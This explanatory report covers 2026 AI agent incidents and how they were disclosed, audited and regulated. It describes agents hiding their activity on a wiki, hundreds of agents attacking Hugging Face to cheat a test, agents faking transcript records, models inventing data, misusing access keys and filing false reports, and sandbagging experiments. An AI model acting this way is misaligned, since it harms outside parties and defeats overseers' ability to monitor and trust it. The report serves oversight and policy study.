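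According to the police department's dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The whole delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. The last nine are harder to explain, since the company could identify the victim from the website's address, and police might urgently want to know that a witness was invented. On 6 October, the day before Anthropic told the police, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities of such an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner".

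The other known case from this group concerned the US State Department. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a department official said Anthropic had reported on 8 October that a model under test had filled in visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no intrusion into its systems. In the remarks TVN24 reported, the official did not complain about the delay.

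Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found in these categories had "minimal real-world impact". That is consistent with what the police and the State Department have said. But in the first case, the impact was minimal because of Philadelphia's spam filter, which Anthropic could not have relied on in advance.

### Incidents that OpenAI knew about and did not publish

The clearest case of an undisclosed incident involves DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. From mid-May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, using it as a message board to discuss technical tasks and how to conceal their activity. A moderator began deleting the pages in June. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August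 while searching for unauthorised activity by agents.

Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that the pair found the activity by searching the open web. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they linked the edits to the company through public server logs and usernames, about half of which seemed to refer to OpenAI. This worked because the agents had left traces on a public site, and nobody could have found the Medicare breach this way.

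Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, also describes weeks of silence. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after the Reuters report.

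OpenAI said it had treated the wiki activity as *misalignment*, similar to examples it had already published, and not as a security incident. It had usually reported misalignment in research publications. It denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

OpenAI was applying the distinction between a security breach and misbehaviour to its own conduct, and nobody outside was in a position to disagree. The distinction is real, and a company that published every odd action by a model would bury the serious ones. But the website's moderator had been deleting pages while agents created backups, and an explanation would have helped the moderator whichever label was correct. The accounts of the incident do not mention OpenAI notifying the site. Constantin (2026),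 in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, adds that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed set deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

OpenAI acknowledged some incidents besides the wiki only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Google confirmed its own May test incident in September, also after a press report. The dates do not show whether Google had missed the incident, was investigating it or had decided not to disclose it.

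Outsiders also added to what OpenAI disclosed about its agents' activity on American government websites. On 25 September the company said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and with Census Bureau data, and that it had found no access to non-public information. The same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that Transluce also found activity on other federal and state sites, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

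### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the rules it had promised after the wiki report. The framework, which OpenAI calls voluntary, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had previously disclosed cases in an "ad hoc" way, often waiting until it could put several into one report or into a new model's system card.

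Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside and whether to publish. They put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
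| Minor investigation | needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | complex, may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | none |

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases in which the public has the least at stake, while an incident with an outside victim may have no deadline. Delaying publication makes sense for such incidents because they take longer to investigate and early publication could expose a victim's unrepaired system, but the victim needs a private warning much sooner. Kwon's later promise to notify affected parties immediately would meet that need if OpenAI keeps it.

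Two days after the framework appeared, someone in Gallagher's office read about the 6-day and 12-day targets and asked McDonald whether either applied to the Medicare breach. An official of the affected government had to work out from news reports when the company might disclose the breach publicly.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, lists them, and all involved unreleased models or training runs:

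- An unreleased model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it used to continue long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model used someone else's access key without permission while looking for earnings figures, then made the figures up.
- Unreleased models uploaded data to public file-hosting services so that they could cite it as a source.
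- Research models used an internal software repository to pass messages.
- Agents working as a group shared files over the public internet, although their task required them to use only local files.

These reports gave outsiders details they could not have found themselves, including some that embarrassed the company, but they arrived late. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour within the past six months, although one upload happened in October 2025 and the group's file-sharing in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If OpenAI's dates are right, nobody there noticed the October upload for at least four months.

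The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded at least five weeks before. OpenAI had also emailed Services Australia six days before. It said the reports were an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of cases. Leaving the breach out gave the agency time to respond, but a reader who took the six reports as representative of what OpenAI knew would have thought the incidents much less serious than the company did.

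Under the framework, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish. Employees can ask for disclosure but cannot require it, and outsiders have no way to appeal. The company said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### The White House demand

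Anthropic published its report on the September discoveries late on Friday 9 October. The report described four types of unintended behaviour, including submitting forms that the model should not have. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. The company did not name the outside organisations, some of which had asked not to be named, but the Philadelphia police had identified themselves in a press release that morning. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

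The same day, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI development and safety, responded much more sharply. The unit, led by Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, called the incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the affected parties and the public and make amends to those harmed.

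The Force also said that all AI companies must promptly disclose incidents involving their models, repair the damage, and cooperate with the owners of affected systems and with law enforcement. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

The legal force of the demand is doubtful. UA.News and TVN24 both cite Axios as noting that the statement specified neither an enforcement mechanism nor penalties. In these accounts, the statement called for prompt disclosure but gave no deadline in days and no threshold for what counts as an incident. Until then the administration had relied on self-regulation and voluntary commitments. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering the government, which matters to firms that sell to federal agencies and that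 the government can pressure in other ways. But a victim could not sue under the statement over a notice that arrived three days late, as they might under a statute with a fixed deadline.

Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October inquiry that they would welcome such a regime. Much will depend on when the reporting deadline starts to run. A deadline of three days after discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost four weeks and the Philadelphia notice by six days. It would not have shortened the 54 and 72 days in which the companies had the evidence in their own records but had not found it. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor agents while they are connected to other people's systems, and give someone outside the company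 the means to check this monitoring.

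## Outside evaluators and how much they are shown

About two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, and Redwood Research (2026) posted the same text under the same title. OpenAI published its own report that day. It had asked advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate that report's main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

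### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR's policy is to take no payment for this kind of assessment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to do the analysis.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continuing break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's plans to repair it.

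The investigators worked mainly from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission inside OpenAI's systems, and from transcripts that each showed what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators couldn't search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for whatever they wanted.

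OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and it believed it had found the agent behind six more.

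Any outsider who doubts a sample could use the same method, which compares one record with another. But in this case OpenAI supplied both records, so the comparison could not have revealed anything missing from both.

The biggest gap in METR's access was the model itself. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the agents had done, but it could not rerun the model under different instructions to see what else it might do.

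There was also far too much material for three people to read. METR used copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise the transcripts, although the other 5% or so of the agents had run on Sol. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case Sol failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

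OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote on the first page that OpenAI had not, except where noted. METR also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

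METR's report expanded on OpenAI's earlier description of the message board, given in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that figure with an earlier belief that only one or two had taken part. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

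Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked commands or results, all of which appear to have been small experiments. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning directly. Readers who want to judge the agents' motives therefore depend on METR's report.

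METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst future incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Four kinds of access

In 2024, most outside auditors of leading models had only *black-box access*, which meant they could send a model questions and read its answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors also needed to examine the model's inner workings and the company's documents.

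Black-box access is easy to grant and discloses little. An auditor can use it to run standard tests for dangerous abilities and to try to get past the safeguards. It works better if the company supplies several versions of the model and lets the auditor switch the classifiers off. But the auditor sees only the behaviour that their questions happen to bring out, and learns nothing about models the company hasn't mentioned.

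Reasoning traces and logs show how a model arrived at an action. METR could not have established why the agents attacked Hugging Face from the attack alone, because an agent might break into the same server either to steal answers or to study the scoring system. But a model may not write down everything that influences it, and the faked commands in the OpenAI transcripts show that an agent can corrupt the evidence. Evaluators also see logs only from the runs that a company chooses to hand over.

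With *white-box access*, the auditor can work directly with the weights, studying the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer) and *fine-tuning* it (training it further). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that questioning the model did not reveal. But the auditor cannot learn from the weights who uses the model inside the company or whether anyone followed the rules before releasing it. The weights are also what a thief would most want to steal.

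Evaluators can also learn how a company has behaved from documents and interviews. Incident reports show what the company already knew, decision records show whether staff followed its safety policy, and records of computing use may point to an undisclosed training run. But an auditor who has only paperwork cannot tell whether the company's own tests were any good.

These kinds of access are most useful in combination. Suppose an auditor reads in a company's documents that a model failed a test of hacking ability. Access to the logs would let the auditor check whether the test took place as described, and permission to fine-tune the model would let them check whether the result understated the model's ability. Staff may know of a later test that had a different result.

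### Assurance levels

The most detailed current proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want auditors to examine whole companies, including the models they use internally. They also define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What could still go unnoticed | Cost |
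|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | queries to several versions, reasoning output, a few internal documents | any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that take skilled elicitation | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | removable safeguards, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | long-running concealment; hidden training runs; problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
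| AAL-3, high | several years | white-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the two higher levels perhaps during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They said AAL-4, which would be strict enough to verify an agreement between rival governments, was not then feasible.

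An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Both can catch carelessness, and an AAL-2 auditor can also catch a company that reports only its favourable test results. Neither level is designed to find a model that a determined company has hidden, so the recommended levels would help more with flaws that a developer has overlooked than with flaws it is concealing.

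METR's investigation does not exactly match any level of the scheme. The investigators had detailed records of an incident, which auditors would normally receive only at AAL-2 or above, but they had only six days on site and a narrow set of questions. Their $400,000 of model use alone was within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues are frank about what each kind of audit would miss. They also note that a contributor need not agree with every claim.

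### When a model performs below its ability

Finding no dangerous ability in a model is reassuring only if the model performed at its best. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes that hard to know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators could spot it. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

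The researchers split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Some underperformed on certain tests and could score at least 10 percentage points higher on one of them. The others were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team, acting as the evaluators, received the models and their test scores and had to work out which ones were sandbagging. It also had a weaker model, known to be honest, for comparison.

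A practice game with simpler models went fairly well, though the blue team missed one sandbagger in 40 hours of work. (The hours count everyone's time together.) The main game had two phases with the same five models:

| Phase | Methods allowed | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading transcripts, prompting, reading activations | 160 hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | the above, plus fine-tuning | 80 hours | 2 of 5 |

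In the first phase, the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. It relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the models' odd habits misled it. Probes, which are simple statistical detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

Fine-tuning worked best. Training a model on a single correct answer to the kind of question in the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagger, and it exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score could mean either that the model had been holding back or that it had just learned something.

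Fine-tuning helps an evaluator tell a regulator how well a model can perform, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Regulators need to know this to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be. But a higher score after fine-tuning does not establish why the first score was low, which regulators would need to know before accusing a company of rigging a test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before they rely on a test result. An outside evaluator can repeat it only if the developer allows fine-tuning, which is a strong argument against limiting evaluators to queries.

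Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, counting the practice game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate general detection rates from the scores of one and two out of five. The red team also built its sandbaggers deliberately, so they are more like a dishonest developer's models than a model that starts to underperform by itself. A model that did so might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, or it might resist fine-tuning better than these did. The tests all had clear right answers, and poor performance could be harder to recognise in open-ended work.

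Even when a model isn't sandbagging, its results in one setting may be a poor guide to its behavior in another, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she says. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, so testing one agent alone would not have reproduced it.

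### Is the tested model the one in use?

An audit is of little use to customers who get a different model from the one the auditor examined. A company may innocently update the weights, change the system prompt or adjust a classifier a week after the audit. The difference may also be intentional and proper. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its cyber classifiers because OpenAI wanted to measure what the model could do without them. But a dishonest company could give the auditor a safer model than the one it sells.

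At AAL-2, auditors would use *statistical signatures* to check whether the model they audited is the one the public uses. In a simple version, the auditor sends the same prompts to the audited model and the public one many times and compares how often each gives particular answers. Large differences suggest that the models are not the same. Similar answers are weaker evidence that they are the same, because the models could still differ on prompts the auditor didn't try.

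Comparing hashes of the weights would be more exact. Anthropic already publishes hashes of bug reports it has not revealed. But the auditor would need access to the company's servers or have to trust the company's calculation. AAL-4 would partly address this through hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what it is running. Even if the weights matched, the auditor would still need to check the system prompt, classifiers and tools.

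Brundage and colleagues argue that every audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings should expire automatically when those conditions change. They also propose continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest. A dated certificate without such conditions could mislead the public within days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman responded on 12 September with the same promise for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* could follow a model through training and would not have to reconstruct events afterwards, which would address several of the complaints about METR's investigation.

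Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

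On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings. Depending on what each assessment requires, OpenAI will provide saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because they will get selected resources and not the general access of an employee.

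Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will look for evidence on four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developer.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

All four concern concealment by the model. Apollo plans two public reports.

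### What the evaluators may publish

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

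Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. It is unclear which rule applies to Faculty, whose access and reporting terms Anthropic was still working out in October. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

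Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

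This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, that staff can point out what the documents omit. Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn, and two, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, an employee who hears of the dismissals may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

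### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices. NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform rules for dealing with the companies. CNBC lists questions that remained unsettled, including who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

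Under this wording, either admitting a team for a year or commissioning a short review of a company's paperwork might count as working with an evaluator. OpenAI has presented its four November agreements as fulfilling the commitment. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

None of the accounts of these arrangements describes evaluators having the power to stop anything. They can report a problem to the company and may be able to tell the public, but the company decides whether to pause a training run or delay a release. It could also end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it. A damaging report might still have some effect by worrying customers and regulators, but only if it appears before the release. A company could make several decisions about internal use within Apollo's four months.

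### Capture, leaks, cost and scarce experts

An evaluator who depends on a company for access may go easy on it. On LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers post, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* said METR's report could not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and refuse to invite METR again. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

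The report gives some support to both sides. OpenAI let METR publish that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack and that some had falsified records, so its power to edit the report did not keep all damaging findings out. But the agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which might have been the most embarrassing subject, so control over the questions may have mattered more than control over the text.

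Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. If audits were required by statute, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by withdrawing its invitation.

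The companies worry most that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

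That deals with theft better than with publication. Information about how a model was trained may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of its behaviour. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model in the Hugging Face attack had been trained and used. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement about whether the missing material matters. Giving the full report to a regulator, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, would let someone else check that judgement without revealing the secret to competitors.

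For the largest developers, cost is the weakest objection. OpenAI spent more than $500,000 a day searching its old records, so ten days of that spending would cover a $5 million audit. A small company might find even an AAL-1 audit expensive, but Brundage and colleagues aim their stricter requirements at the few companies closest to the state of the art. They expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, though companies may spend the savings on more thorough checks.

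A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. Most established evaluators are small non-profits, and the same few appear repeatedly. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack, joined OpenAI's embedded programme and was looking into Anthropic's incidents. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would divide a small group of experts among developers and leave fewer people able to compare those developers. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for new auditors and teams drawn from several organisations, so that no single firm needs every skill. They also warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. Accenture can supply staff faster than METR, but it has more business with Anthropic to lose.

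## State laws on reports and audits, and California's shutdown proposal

The agreements with embedded evaluators are voluntary. In the United States, the binding rules written for powerful AI models come from the states. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

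*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind SB 53. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose evidence that the state can use to check their claims and write better laws later.

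### What companies must publish and file

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than that.

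Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

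A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects the weights and who is responsible. It must review the framework every year and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may not lie about those risks or about whether it follows its framework. The company writes the framework itself, but it breaks state law if it doesn't follow it.

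A developer may cut text from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the Act does not require the developer to send the full version to the state automatically.

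Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't get one. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. This duty is meant for systems like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. OES receives the company's own conclusions, and the Act gives it no right to test the model. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a public-records request. The California Legislature's digest of the bill lists them as exempt, along with incident reports and reports from employees.

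### Which incidents count

Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke deception don't count.

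The developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent threat to life, the developer must alert the police or another authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) set out both deadlines in its analysis of the bill.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that this is a high bar. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Medicare breach or the Hugging Face attack, so neither fits the first three categories. A lawyer might argue that the fourth covers the OpenAI agents that falsified records of their actions, but would have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to OES, and SB 53 gives the victim no right to a warning.

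California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A single fine would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, but fines for several violations could add up, and a public court case might do more damage than the fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same companies as SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat violations.

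| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | no | no |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 will require an independent audit every year from 2028, which goes further than the California and New York laws. Those two states depend mainly on what the company chooses to assess and how honestly it describes the result. An independent auditor could catch a careless or selective assessment, but how much else it found would depend on its access.

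In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies with the technical skill to assess AI models for safety risks. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes both. These laws help the state identify competent auditors, but California would need another law to place one inside every large developer.

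### From a veto to a shutdown proposal

Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 amid fears that it would hurt California's AI industry. The bill would have required developers to build shutdown mechanisms into frontier models, test the models extensively and report incidents within 72 hours.

On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and warnings from people in the industry, he issued Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told officials to put SB 813 and AB 1405 into effect sooner. Newsom said that oversight of auditors would start a full year early, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

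1. Developers would have to host an independent verification organisation in their labs.
2. Such an organisation would have to approve the standards used to verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.
3. Frontier models would need a kill switch, which an outside organisation would check regularly.
4. Critical safety incidents would include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

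Governor Newsom's executive order did not itself impose a kill switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Newsom said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

He released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with OES and four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describe the main recommendations, which would change current law as follows:

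| Subject | Current California law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Deadline when danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Safety standards | written by each developer | baseline set by the state |
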